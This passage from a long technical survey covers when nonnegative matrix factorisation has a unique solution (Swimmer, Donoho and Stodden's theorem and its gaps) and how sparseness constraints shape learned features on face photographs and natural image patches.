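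No other exact factorisation with four features exists, apart from reordering and rescaling. In any exact NMF, an image can use a feature only if the feature's support lies inside the image's. A usable feature is therefore either a single pixel or the pair of pixels that makes up one image. If no feature is the left-arm-up pixel alone, then images 1 and 2, which both contain that pixel, each need a two-pixel feature that no other image can use. Checking every case this way shows that any mixture of single pixels and complete images needs at least five features.

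Both solutions have zero reconstruction error, but a sparseness constraint can distinguish them. The result depends on whether the constraint applies to the features or the coefficients. On Hoyer's scale, the single-pixel features score 1 and their rows of coefficients 0.59, while the complete images score 0.59 and their rows of coefficients 1. Hoyer's penalty on the coefficients is also lower for the complete images, whose coefficients add up to 5.7, against 8 for the single pixels.

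The same reasoning applies to larger data sets. A feature that covers few pixels fits inside many images, so many of its coefficients are nonzero. A feature that covers a complete image fits inside few others, so nearly all of its coefficients are zero. Sparse basis vectors therefore favour small features that recur across images, while sparse coefficients favour large features that each account for most of a few images.

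The table alone doesn't show which solution is correct. The arms are the true parts only because we built the images from arms. A program that drew four fixed poses would produce the same table, but the true components would be the poses.

A third position for each arm removes the ambiguity. There are now 6 pixels and 9 images, and M = 6. The six single pixels still work as features, but using complete images would take nine. Mixing the two takes at least eight. For example, without a feature for the left arm in the middle position, each of the three images with the arm there needs its own feature, which makes 5 + 3 = 8. With six features, the parts are therefore the only exact solution, and NMF can find them without a sparseness constraint. The number of parts is the sum of the positions of each arm, while the number of complete images is the product, so as positions are added, parts soon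 require far fewer features.

### Donoho and Stodden's cones

In 2003 Donoho and Stodden asked when NMF has a single solution and when that solution is correct. They treat each image as a point in a space with one axis per pixel. Pixel values are never negative, so all the points lie in one corner of this space, the positive orthant. The images that can be made by adding features in any non-negative amounts form a cone with the features along its edges. An exact factorisation with M features corresponds to a cone with M edges that contains all the data points and fits inside the orthant. The factorisation is unique if only one such cone exists.

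If every pixel in every image has some brightness, none of the points lie on the orthant's boundary, and more than one cone within the orthant can contain them. The orthant is itself such a cone, with the single pixels as its edges. Adding a uniform grey to each of these single-pixel features pulls the edges inwards, and if the grey is faint enough, the narrower cone still contains every point. Donoho and Stodden conclude that a unique factorisation requires data with zeros.

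That conclusion is too broad, because the argument uses as many features as there are pixels. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a six-by-six matrix that has no zeros and only one factorisation with M = 3. One feature is (α, 1, 1, α, 0, 0), the other two shift it by two and four pixels, and H is the transpose of W. The factorisation is unique for α = 0.1 and 0.3 but not for 0.5 and 0.7. The features have the same zeros in all four cases, so the positions of the zeros alone do not determine whether the factorisation is unique. The features' sparseness on Hoyer's scale is 0.62 and 0.48 in the two unique cases and 0.38 and 0.33 in the others.

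To guarantee a unique and correct solution, Donoho and Stodden propose three rules for a collection of images:

1. Each image is a sum of P parts, each in one of A positions, with non-negative coefficients.
2. For each position of each part, some pixel lights up only when that part is in that position. They call this separability.
3. The collection contains all the combinations of positions, of which there are A to the power P.

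Under these rules, according to their theorem, NMF with A × P features can return only the true parts in their various positions.

To check the theorem, they built Swimmer, a set of 256 noise-free images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each image shows a figure with a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each, and each limb takes one of four positions. They ran Lee and Seung's published code on the images, and the 16 resulting features matched the 16 limb positions well, but several also contained a faint image of the torso.

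### The torso and a gap in the proof

The ghosts arise because every image contains exactly one position of each limb, not because the algorithm fails. A factorisation can therefore add the torso at quarter strength to all 16 features, or at full strength to the four positions of one limb, and still reproduce it correctly in every image. *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2016) shows that Swimmer has infinitely many exact factorisations, one for each way of dividing the torso among the limbs. None of those with 16 features isolates the torso, because the limbs need all 16. Donoho and Stodden call the torso a deviation from their rules "of small importance". That is fair for the limbs, but the torso is also a part of the figure, and NMF does not find it.

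A more serious problem is that the theorem's proof needs, for each limb position, 15 linearly independent images in which that position is absent, and Swimmer doesn't have them. Each limb is in exactly one of four positions in every image, so the coefficients for those positions add up to one. The sums for the four limbs are therefore always equal, which puts three linear constraints on the 16 coefficients. This reduces the rank of the data from 16 to 13, and the images that lack a given limb position have a rank of only 12. Gillis and Luce (2013), in *Robust Near-Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Using Linear Optimization*, also give a rank of 13 for Swimmer, and point out that an exact non-negative factorisation still needs 16 features.

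The error comes from Donoho and Stodden's claim that, in the average of all images that lack one limb position and show another, the pixels marking every other position are zero. These pixels are not all zero, because the remaining limbs still appear in the images. A limb that can take any of its four positions contributes a quarter of full brightness at each.

When each part has only two positions, the theorem is false as well as unproved. The four images of the two-armed figure satisfy all three rules, yet they have two exact factorisations. Laurberg and colleagues print the same matrix, with its rows in another order, and trace it to a 1974 note by Thomas, but they use it to show that two factorisations of the same data need not be related by an invertible M by M matrix. They also describe one of their own theorems as a stronger version of Donoho and Stodden's, but their theorem assumes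 that M equals the rank of the data, so it does not cover Swimmer.

Pan and Doshi-Velez published the correction. They give the matrix again, with a fifth pixel that is always dark, and also require each part to have more than two positions. They take the rest of the theorem as given and do not repair the step about independent images.

A counting argument can replace that step. With the torso removed from Swimmer, consider the left arm. No feature can show it in two positions. If only one feature shows a given position, every image with the arm there must use that feature at the same strength, so the feature can't contain anything else. The features without the left arm must then rebuild the other three limbs, which takes 12 features by the same argument applied to a smaller figure. Four more cover the arm, for a total of 16. If instead at least two features show each position of the arm,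 the features used when the arm is in one position must still number at least 12 to rebuild the other limbs. The arm's other three positions add at least six more, for a total of at least 18, which is too many. So 16 features can only be the 16 limb positions. With two positions per part, the same count gives exactly as many features as there are part positions, so it doesn't rule out the second solution in the toy example.

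One ambiguity remains even with three or more positions. Suppose a shoulder pixel is lit wherever the arm points. The second rule allows this as long as each position also has its own pixel. The shoulder can then be moved from the arm's features to those of a leg, just as the torso can. Donoho and Stodden's theorem avoids this by considering only features that are linear combinations of the true ones, but they drop this restriction when they conclude that any factorisation must recover the parts. Pan and Doshi-Velez show that such pixels, lit in all the positions of one part, are the only remaining source of ambiguity. They suggest first removing pixels that never change, then factorising. Laurberg and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to use a variant of NMF that learns a constant background separately.

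### What a unique factorisation requires

Real data rarely contain every combination of a few parts, so later work looks for conditions on W and H that make the factorisation unique. Laurberg and colleagues prove that one necessary condition is that no feature's support lies inside another's. If a mouth feature lies inside a whole-face feature, one can subtract a little of the mouth from the face and raise the mouth's coefficient in every image that uses the face. The reconstruction stays the same and no entry becomes negative, so the factorisation is not unique. The same condition applies to H, where the images that use one feature cannot all use another feature as well.

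This rules out global features in any unique factorisation with two or more features, because a feature that is non-zero at every pixel contains the supports of all the others. It also rules out features that every image uses. Uniqueness therefore requires some zeros in every feature and in every row of coefficients, but these zeros do not guarantee it.

*Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (September 2026) gives a condition for uniqueness that an analyst can check from the data. The factorisation with M features is unique if M pixels and M images can be paired so that each pixel is lit in its own image and dark in the other M − 1. A formula then gives each feature and its coefficients from one column and one row of V. In effect, each feature needs a pixel that no other feature lights and an image in which it appears alone. Swimmer fails this test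 because no limb ever appears alone. For a mouth to be one of the features, a set of face photographs would need one that shows only a mouth.

Separability in one factor is a weaker assumption. For text, it means that each topic has a word that no other topic uses. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) calls such assumptions legitimate to some extent, but warns that the risk of their not holding is sometimes considerable.

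The sufficiently scattered condition is weaker than separability. Each pixel has M values, one per feature, so it is a point in a space with M axes. Separability of the features requires each axis to contain at least one of these points. Scattering requires only that the cone around the points contain a round cone that touches every wall of the orthant, as *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) explains. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami proved that the factorisation is unique if both factors are sufficiently scattered, according to *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017). The result assumes that M equals the rank of the data, so it does not apply to Swimmer either.

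Scattered features must be somewhat sparse. *Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors* (March 2026) cites earlier results that each feature must have at least M − 1 zeros, where M is the number of features. In Gillis's face example, which has 49 features of 361 pixels, that means at least 48 zeros per feature. Plain NMF set more than half the entries of W to zero on those faces, so this minimum is easy to reach, but uniqueness also depends on where the zeros fall.

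Adding a criterion for choosing among exact factorisations can weaken the conditions the data must meet for a unique solution. Minimum-volume NMF chooses the factorisation whose features enclose the least volume. Its solution is unique if the coefficients alone are sufficiently scattered, a theorem that *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tucker Decompositions* (2025) restates. The March 2026 paper instead chooses the largest volume and proves uniqueness when the features are sufficiently scattered. Minimising volume tends to favour sparse coefficients, and maximising it tends to favour sparse features. In the two-armed example, the four complete images are the corners of a flat square and enclose no volume, while the four single pixels enclose a solid. The smallest volume therefore selects the prototypes and the largest selects the parts, although neither theorem covers this example, where M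 exceeds the rank. The March 2026 paper also describes maximum-volume features as easier to interpret, but it bases this on their sparseness rather than on evidence about readers.

Hoyer's constraint can also remove rival solutions, as it does for the two arms. Theis, Stadlthanner and Tanaka, in *First Results on Uniqueness of Sparse Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, prove that the projection step in his algorithm has a unique solution and that his procedure finds it. This does not make the whole factorisation unique, but they also give uniqueness results for the full model, which Laurberg and colleagues describe as strong.

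In *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2012), Gillis instead transforms the data before factorising them, to make the solutions sparser and the problem better posed. Under separability, this provably gives an optimal, sparse solution. For matrices of rank three, it leaves only finitely many exact factorisations.

*A review of NMF, PLSA, LBA, EMA, and LCA* (2025) proves that the NMF solution is unique exactly when the solutions of several related topic and latent-class models are. Tri-factorisation, which learns a third matrix between W and H, is never unique without extra constraints. *Sparsity Induced Identifiability in Matrix Tri-Factorisation* (July 2026) studies which properties of the true factors can still be recovered using sparseness.

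### Finding the solution, with and without noise

Even a unique factorisation may be hard to compute. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2011), in *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, cite Vavasis's proof that exact NMF is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. Their own algorithm takes polynomial time for any fixed M, but the exponent grows roughly as M² × 2^M, which is in the thousands for M = 6. They also show that an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than M would solve 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, much faster than computer scientists believe possible.

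The problem is tractable under separability, which means that each feature has a pixel no other feature uses. That pixel's row in V is a scaled copy of the feature's row in H. The task is then to find M such pixels, one for each feature, and Arora and colleagues do this in polynomial time, even with moderate noise.

Typical problems may be easier than the worst case. Bjorck, Kabra and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Loss Landscape in Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, study matrices generated from random non-negative factors. They prove that the error is very likely to be convex along a straight line from a random starting point to the planted factors, and that this becomes more likely as the matrices grow. Experiments on real data show a similar pattern. This helps to explain why simple algorithms reach low errors, but it is little evidence that they recover the true parts. The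 factors in the paper's illustration are drawn from a half-normal distribution and have practically no zeros, so by the nested-support condition other factorisations fit equally well.

Laurberg and colleagues prove that if the noise-free factorisation is unique and the noise is small, the errors in W and H are also small. They illustrate this with pictures of a man, a dog and the sun, added together in every combination, running the algorithm from 100 starting points. Under random noise, the learned features were noisy versions of the three pictures. They also tested what happens when one object hides another, as in photographs. Adding the man and the dog gives a brightness of 2 where they overlap, and they gradually lowered this value. Beyond a certain point, the learned features became the man without the overlap, the dog without the overlap, and the overlap itself. This failure is more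 worrying for image data than the effect of random noise, because objects in photographs do hide one another.

*Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks* (Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla, 2025) reports a more recent simulation comparing four methods. The researchers multiplied two known matrices, added a little noise and tried to recover the components with PCA, plain NMF, an NMF that makes one factor sparse, and Bayesian NMF. The Bayesian version assumes that large entries are exponentially rarer than small ones in both factors, which works much like a penalty on the sum of the entries. The researchers paired each learned component with a true one and averaged the correlations. Bayesian NMF recovered the components best, and they adopted it for their brain-imaging data.

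Inconsistent descriptions of the test data weaken this result. The planted components are described as sparse in the main text, but according to the appendix every entry was drawn from a uniform distribution. A long vector drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 scores only about 0.13 on Hoyer's scale and has almost no zeros. If the appendix is right, the true factors were not sparse and the factorisation was not unique, so the ranking does not show which method recovers sparse parts. The researchers also gave every method the correct number of components, which an analyst of real data does not know.

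### The wrong number of features or the wrong sparseness

With too few features, NMF has to merge parts. Gillis and Glineur ran it on Swimmer with M = 8, half the number of limb positions. The features were fairly sparse, but each mixed several limbs. Their underapproximation method produced eight features that each showed a single body part, though eight such features can't cover all 16 limb positions and the torso.

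Setting M to the rank of the data would give 13 for Swimmer, three too few. Gillis and Luce show how this low rank causes a fast method for separable data to fail. The method picks one pixel at a time and removes whatever that pixel explains. After 13 steps nothing remains, and it stops with three limb positions missing. Their own method, based on linear programming, found all 16 without being given the number. Another method succeeded only if it happened to start from a limb pixel. The chance of that was about 77%, because limbs account for 48 of the 62 pixels that ever light up in their version of Swimmer. When it started from a torso pixel, it needed 17 features.

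Too many features bring back the ambiguity. Pan and Doshi-Velez note that if M − 1 features already fit the data exactly, the last one can be almost anything, because its coefficients can be zero. In the example with three positions per arm, the nine complete images become an exact solution once M reaches 9. The total penalty on the coefficients is then lower for the complete images (12.7) than for the six arm positions (18). With M = 6 and a light penalty, no such alternative was available. Whether sparse coefficients lead to prototypes thus depends partly on how many features the analyst allows.

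A fixed sparseness level can be too high or too low. With two positions per arm, the only exact solutions have features that score 1 or 0.59, so any other required level causes an error. In Swimmer, a six-pixel limb in a 1,024-pixel image scores 0.95. At a required level of 0.98, a feature of evenly bright pixels would cover only two or three pixels, a fragment of a limb. At 0.8, every feature must have at least 52 non-zero pixels. Even a complete swimmer has only 36 and scores 0.84, so no feature could fit inside any image, and an exact factorisation would be impossible.

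## What the learned features look like on face images

No list of correct parts exists for face photographs, so researchers who factorise them have mostly judged the results by looking at the basis images. Much of NMF's reputation for finding parts, and much of the case for sparseness constraints, is based on these images.

### Lee and Seung's experiment

The best-known pictures come from an experiment that Lee and Seung published in 1999. They used 2,429 frontal face images, hand-aligned on a 19 by 19 pixel grid. Gillis and many others later reused this dataset, which is often called CBCL after the MIT centre that supplied it. Lee and Seung gave every image the same average brightness and contrast, then learned 49 features with each of VQ, PCA and NMF.

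VQ learned whole-face prototypes. Some PCA features looked like distorted whole faces, and many had no obvious visual meaning. The NMF features were small regions showing several versions of mouths, noses and other facial parts, in different positions or shapes. NMF builds each face from a selection of these versions. Lee and Seung measured fit with a likelihood, but report that squared error gives similar features.

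They also note that independent component analysis (ICA), a relative of PCA whose coefficients are meant to be statistically independent, gives holistic features on the same faces. They argue that the parts of a face tend to occur together, so a method that requires independence is badly suited to finding them.

The way they prepared the images could have produced some of the sparseness. They set each photograph's mean and standard deviation to 0.25 and cut off values below 0 or above 1, which turned every pixel more than one standard deviation darker than average completely black. Black pixels push features towards zero (see the first section). A later run suggests that black pixels were not essential for sparseness. Gillis's *Sparse and Unique Nonnegative Matrix Factorization Through Data Preprocessing* (2012) applies plain NMF to every third face (810 faces) in a version of the data with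 no zeros, and 53% of the entries of the 49 features are still zero.

Lee and Seung also describe the coefficients as sparse, and consider sparseness in both factors crucial to a parts-based representation. Later measurements found sparseness only in the features. In Gillis and Glineur's test, NMF's features averaged 0.66 on Hoyer's sparseness scale, against 0.22 for PCA's, but the coefficients averaged 0.22 for both methods. So NMF can produce features that look like parts even when nearly every face uses nearly every feature.

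In their 1999 article, Lee and Seung do not claim that non-negativity is sufficient for learning parts. They expect difficulty with objects photographed from extremely different viewpoints and with highly articulated objects, and think these cases will need models with several layers of hidden variables. NMF also learns nothing about how parts relate to one another, as they point out, so the model allows a face to have two mouths.

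### Global features on the ORL photographs

Li, Hou and colleagues (2001) made the first serious challenge to the claim that NMF learns parts of faces, in *Learning Spatially Localized, Parts-Based Representation*. They ran plain NMF on the ORL database, which has ten photographs of each of 40 people, and got only global features. Their local NMF, which penalises overlap between features, gave local features on the same photographs.

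Hoyer reran the plain NMF experiment and again got global features. In *ORL Images*, a worked example in the documentation of the software library Nimfa, plain NMF with 25 features also gives global ones, while a factorisation with a sparseness constraint gives local ones. *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2016) uses 100 features and describes most of the NMF ones as holistic, although most face parts are visible in them. The paper is mainly about autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their input through a layer of hidden units, whose weights can be displayed like basis images. An autoencoder with a soft penalty on negative weights gave sparser features that showed only a few parts of the face. The paper attributes the holistic NMF features to the strict ban on negative weights, but this can't be the general explanation, since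 Lee and Seung imposed the same ban and got parts.

Li and colleagues attributed the difference to alignment. This is plausible, because when the mouth sits at a different height in each photograph, no small group of pixels brightens and darkens together as a mouth, so a small feature cannot represent it.

Gillis and Glineur partly tested whether good alignment makes NMF features local by factorising 20 photographs of a single motionless face under a moving lamp. Only the light moved, so the alignment is essentially perfect. Plain NMF with five features produced whole faces lit from different directions. Only 1% of the features' entries were zero, and their average sparseness was 0.09. Good alignment is therefore not enough to make NMF features local. It may still be necessary, because only the lighting varied in this set, and a compact region would have described that poorly. Their underapproximation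 method, applied one feature at a time, extracted a fully lit face first and then light from the right, left, bottom and top. These are arguably the true components of the data, although none is a part of the face.

The ORL photographs are also larger than the CBCL faces, at 112 by 92 pixels, but image size is unlikely to be the obstacle. Mairal and colleagues ran NMF on another collection, Extended Yale B, whose images have three times as many pixels as ORL's, and found that NMF's features were more localised than PCA's.

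The small number of people in the dataset may matter more. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, learned 26 features from a reduced version of the ORL photographs and identified the five photographs most strongly associated with each. Often all five showed the same person, and a feature tied to one person behaves much like a prototype.

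The ORL photographs are also very alike. Khalafyan and colleagues measure the cosine distance between images, which is 0 if two images differ only in overall brightness and 1 if no pixel is lit in both. The largest distance between any two ORL photographs is 0.21. In UTKFace, a more varied collection of 23,708 faces, it is 0.64, though the maximum tends to grow with the size of the collection. The features learned from ORL also overlap more than those from UTKFace, which highlight various parts of the face. In the previous section's geometric picture, similar images form a narrow bundle of points, and a bundle well away from the boundary of the orthant fits inside a cone whose edges have no zeros. The motionless face also fits this account, since a single feature captures more than 70% of the information in its 20 photographs.

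Gillis attributes local features to the need for each one to recur in many photographs. This need cannot fully explain them, because it is just as great on the ORL face images, where the learned features were global.

Each of these comparisons varies more than one factor. Shifting each CBCL face by a random pixel or two, with nothing else changed, would test alignment directly. Until someone does that, alignment is one of several possible explanations, and the similarity of the photographs seems at least as plausible.

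### Hoyer's switch between global and local

Hoyer's 2004 experiments are more informative because they vary the constraint on the same photographs. On the CBCL faces, he set the sparseness of the features to 0.8, then to 0.2, and in a third run set the sparseness of the coefficients to 0.8 and left the features unconstrained. On the ORL faces, he increased the sparseness of the features in steps.

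| Photographs | Constraint | What the constraint requires | What appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CBCL | Features at 0.8 | At least 22 of 361 pixels in each feature | Local features, similar to plain NMF's |
| CBCL | Features at 0.2 | At least 238 of 361 pixels in each feature | Global features |
| CBCL | Coefficients at 0.8 | At least 114 of 2,429 faces using each feature | Global features, similar to VQ's prototypes |
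| ORL | Features at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.75 | At least about a quarter, a sixth and a fifteenth of the image in each feature | A change from global to local features |

The third column follows from Potluru and colleagues' bound on the number of non-zero entries, and it helps to separate what Hoyer discovered from what he imposed through the sparseness constraint. At a sparseness of 0.2, every feature has to cover at least about two thirds of the image. The features in that run therefore had to be global, and no data set or algorithm could have produced one that showed only an eye.

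The run at a sparseness of 0.8 is more informative, because the constraint allowed scattered pixels but the learned features occupied compact regions. This is not very surprising, since plain NMF already does much the same on these faces. Hoyer chose 0.8 because it is slightly above the average sparseness that plain NMF reaches. Gillis and Glineur reported 0.66 for plain NMF, so this average depends on the image preparation, the algorithm or both.

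The run with sparse coefficients places no condition on the pixels, yet its features became whole faces. As the previous section explained, sparse coefficients favour large features that each account for most of a few images. Hoyer says the constraint pushes each coefficient to represent more of the image. If each of the 49 features serves only the minimum of 114 faces, the average face has 2.3 features to draw on, compared with one in VQ.

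The ORL face images are the harder test, because plain NMF fails to learn local features from them. Hoyer's sparseness constraint did produce local features, and at a sparseness of 0.75 they resembled those of local NMF. He adds that the representation is not very sensitive to the exact sparseness level. This is slightly at odds with his description of a switch from global to local features between 0.5 and 0.75, and without a measure of locality we cannot tell where the switch happens.

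The ORL result does not depend on Hoyer's program. Ho, Van Dooren and Blondel (2008), in *Descent methods for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, developed an algorithm that improves one feature or one row of coefficients at a time. They applied it to the full-size ORL photographs with 49 features. In two runs they fixed the features' sparseness at 0.6 and 0.7 on Hoyer's scale. In two others they allowed at most 20% or 10% of each feature's pixels to be non-zero. They describe the results as a part-based decomposition with local features. They also rebuilt the faces using 49 sparse features that were each either present at a fixed strength or absent.

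Looking at the pictures is a quite reliable way to judge the change from global to local features. Hoyer changed only one setting, and a reader needs no training to see whether a feature fills the frame or sits in one corner of it. A second group also got local features, using different code.

In all of these experiments, the researchers judged for themselves whether the features were parts, knowing which constraint had produced which picture. They had no outlines of eyes and noses to compare the features with, and they did not count how many of the 49 features showed a nameable part and how many showed a patch of cheek. It is also easy to focus on the clearest examples in a page of small images. The researchers could have scored the features without much difficulty, either by measuring what share of a feature's weight lies in its largest connected region or by asking people who don't know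 the method to name what they see.

The analyst sets the typical size of the features by choosing the sparseness level. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 on Hoyer's scale shrinks the smallest area a feature can cover by a factor of almost four. Someone who wants eyes and noses can raise the sparseness until features of about that size appear. The data still determine where the features lie and what shape they take.

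### Four methods on two sets of faces

Mairal and colleagues made the broadest visual comparison. They used PCA, NMF, dictionary learning and sparse PCA to learn 49 features from the CBCL faces and 49 from Extended Yale B, which has 2,414 photographs of 192 by 168 pixels. Dictionary learning and sparse PCA both penalise the coefficients, but only sparse PCA also constrains the features. They set the penalty so that each photograph used about ten features, and tried several settings of sparse PCA's constraint on the features.

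PCA's features spread over the whole image on both face data sets, while NMF's were more localised. Of the four methods, only sparse PCA let the researchers control how sparse the learned features were. They also report localised features from dictionary learning, but only on a third data set, of natural image patches. This agrees with Hoyer's result that using ten of 49 features for each face does not by itself make the features small.

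The comparison adds a second collection of face images on which plain NMF works without an added sparseness constraint. It is harder to use for comparing constraints, because Mairal and colleagues subtracted the average image before running every method except NMF. A small region in one of the other methods' features could therefore just as easily represent a difference from the average eyebrow as an eyebrow. The researchers call the comparison qualitative, and the only score they give is the share of non-zero entries.

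### How small the features can get

Using 810 CBCL faces, Gillis measured the effects of increasing sparseness. He penalised only the features and kept the best of ten random starts for each setting.

| Method | Zeros in the features | Average pixels per feature | Zeros in the coefficients | Reconstruction error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain NMF | 53% | 169 | 11% | 8.0% |
| Light penalty | 78% | 81 | 5% | 8.3% |
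| Medium penalty | 91% | 32 | 2% | 9.2% |
| Heavy penalty | 95% | 19 | 1% | 10.3% |

Shrinking the features from 169 pixels to 81 lowers accuracy only slightly, but further reductions lower it more. The coefficient column gives information that pictures of the features leave out. As the features shrink, representing each face takes more of them, until the average face requires more than 48 of the 49. A reader can take in each feature at a glance but has to combine almost all of them to understand one face.

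The new method in Gillis's 2012 paper gets similar features by altering the photographs before factorising them. It subtracts from each photograph a non-negative combination of the others, chosen to remove as much as possible without going far below zero. What remains is what distinguishes that face. Gillis points to eyebrows in some photographs, and to glasses, moustaches, noses or mouths in others. Running NMF on these remainders gave features that were 95% zeros and comparable to those from the heavy penalty. This suggests that the "parts" in such pictures may be the places where faces differ most, which are not necessarily the parts a person would divide a face into.

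*Identification of NMF by choosing maximum-volume basis vectors*, the March 2026 paper from the previous section, repeats the 49-feature experiment on all 2,429 faces without a sparseness target. The features chosen to enclose the largest volume were sparser than those chosen to enclose the smallest, and had visible eyes and noses.

### Different random starts

NMF starts from random numbers, so a published set of basis images is one of many possible results. In several of these studies, it is the best result from a few runs.

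Gillis reran the heavy penalty and his own method from 100 random starts each. The penalised runs had an average error of 9.96%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points, and three of them missed the required sparseness by a wide margin. His own method averaged 9.94%, with about half the standard deviation, and never missed the required sparseness. The fit therefore hardly depends on the start, but these errors don't measure whether the features do.

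Khalafyan and colleagues compared the features themselves, using plain NMF on UTKFace photographs reduced to 50 by 50 pixels. They paired the features from two runs one to one to minimise the total cosine distance. In one test, the two runs used the same photographs but different random starts. In the other, each run used a different half of the collection, and they corrupted the second half by inverting each pixel's brightness with 25% probability. The table gives the median distance between paired features.

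| Number of features | Different random starts | Clean half against damaged half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 36 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 72 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 108 | 0.04 | 0.28 |

With 36 features, most reappear almost unchanged when learning begins from a new random start. They also stay fairly similar under heavy noise and with a new set of faces, but this similarity falls steadily as the number of features increases. The researchers had estimated from a separate calculation that about 30 features suit this collection, and they regard the features as stable near that number. They cannot explain why the random start affects the features more at 72 than at 108.

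Some matches failed completely, which the medians do not show. At 36 features, the worst pair from two random starts had a distance of 0.99, so at least one feature had practically no counterpart in the other run, and any interpretation built on it would be lost. Stability also does not show that a feature is a part, since PCA returns the same global features every time. Khalafyan and colleagues note that some pairs far apart by cosine distance still look similar in meaning, but this is again a judgement by eye.

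## Natural images, text and counts: where sparse coefficients give a different result

Requiring sparse coefficients turned the features learned from face photographs into whole faces. Nearly the same requirement produces short, localised edges when the images are small patches of outdoor and everyday scenes.

### From round blobs to oriented edges

Hoyer ran this experiment on small square patches cut from photographs of natural scenes. A high-pass filter first removed gradual changes in brightness, so each pixel's value was how much lighter or darker it was than its surroundings. Some of these values are negative, which NMF does not allow, so Hoyer gave every pixel two entries, one in an ON channel for light contrast and one in an OFF channel for dark contrast. A pixel 0.3 lighter than its surroundings becomes (0.3, 0), and one 0.2 darker becomes (0, 0.2). The retina separates light and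 dark contrast in a similar way. Each learned feature then has an ON picture and an OFF picture, and subtracting OFF from ON shows the feature as a single image.

On natural images, plain NMF gave features that Hoyer calls "simple, dull, circular" blobs. When he fixed the sparseness of each row of coefficients at 0.85 and left the features unconstrained, they became oriented edges and lines, such as a light strip beside a dark one at a particular angle.

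The constraint was close to the one that had produced whole-face features. By Potluru and colleagues' bound, each feature must appear in at least about 2% of the patches, compared with nearly 5% of the photographs in the face experiment.

Sparse coefficients also favour features that account for more of an item, on both faces and image patches. Plain NMF can build an edge from a row of light blobs next to a row of dark ones. A single edge feature needs a smaller total of coefficients, just as one double bar does compared with two single bars. Hoyer's constraint on the rows also favours the edge feature, because it is needed only when that particular edge is present, while a blob is needed for every edge that crosses its position, at any angle. The features grew to fill the whole image on faces, but only to the size of an edge on patches.

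### Olshausen and Field's sparse coding

Sparse coding had already produced edge features in 1996 without requiring nonnegative values. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field looked for features that rebuilt natural images accurately while keeping most coefficients near zero. Their objective has the same form as in Hoyer's 2002 paper, squared error plus λ times a penalty on every coefficient, but the penalty grows with a coefficient's magnitude, whatever its sign. A typical choice is the absolute value or a similar function that is smoother near zero. Since features and coefficients can both be negative, the method doesn't need separate ON and OFF channels.

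The resulting features were localised, oriented and bandpass (each matches detail of a certain width). Simple cells, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex of mammals, respond to patterns with the same three properties. PCA does not produce such features. In another paper, Olshausen and Field (1996) show that the principal components of 8 by 8 patches are not localised and do not give a full set of features resembling simple cells. This is expected if patches come from random positions in a photograph, because contrast then varies about as much in one corner of a patch as in another. Maximising variance therefore does not favour features confined to one corner.

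These features can be compared with neurons, while the face features had no outside standard of comparison. The match is evidence that sparse coding captures something about early vision, but it does not establish that edges are the true parts of a scene, since an object's outline, a shadow and a painted stripe can all produce the same edge.

Mairal and colleagues compared methods on 100,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from a varied collection of photographs. Dictionary learning produced localised features, but PCA and NMF did not. The comparison with PCA is more informative because dictionary learning and PCA both allow negative values and both received patches with the average subtracted. The main differences between them are dictionary learning's sparsity penalty and PCA's requirement that features be orthogonal.

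NMF's failure may be due partly to its input, ordinary brightness values, which contain few zeros. Zeros in the data make zeros in the features more likely. Hoyer split contrast into two channels, which makes at least half the entries of V zero. This difference could also explain why his plain NMF at least found blobs.

### Why an edge is rare and a mouth is not

The difference between faces and patches probably comes from how each kind of image is composed. A patch contains only a few of the many edges it could contain, so any particular edge is rare. Every frontal face has eyes, a nose and a mouth, so a plain mouth feature could not have sparse coefficients, but a feature for a type of whole face could, because each type is rare.

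Suppose every image patch contains three of 100 possible edges, and all combinations are equally common. There are then 161,700 different patches. With 100 edge features, we can build all of them, and each feature appears in only 3% of patches, whereas 100 whole-patch prototypes would match fewer than one patch in a thousand. Aligned faces are much more alike, so a few dozen prototypes can roughly approximate each one.

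This explanation was made after the fact, but several results support it. Mairal and colleagues used about ten features to represent each face and each patch, yet reported that dictionary learning produced localised features only for the patches. The difference therefore does not depend on Hoyer's algorithm or on his ON and OFF channels. Plain NMF also leaves most coefficients on the CBCL faces above zero, which fits the idea that most faces share most features.

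Hoyer built his bar images from random, sparse amounts of six single bars and four double bars, so the true features are known. Non-negative sparse coding recovered all ten. Plain NMF with six features found the single bars, which are enough to rebuild every image exactly, but with ten features it did not find even all the single bars. The sparseness penalty worked because the double bars were true components and each image combined only a few components.

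This explanation is incomplete, because features can be fairly rare and still be parts. A face could combine one of ten types of mouth with one of ten noses and one of ten pairs of eyes. Hoyer's face experiment made such a solution unlikely, because its sparseness constraint could leave the average face with only two or three features, too few to cover the face's separate regions. More features and a milder constraint might produce types of mouth instead of types of face.

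Patches and face photographs also differ in size, alignment and preparation. A useful test would be to cut patches from random positions in the face photographs and run the same method on them. If composition is the reason, the features should be edges, because a random piece of a face contains only a few of many possible edges. Patch size would also matter, because an edge that is local in a patch 16 pixels wide would fill one four pixels wide.

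### Topics in an encyclopaedia

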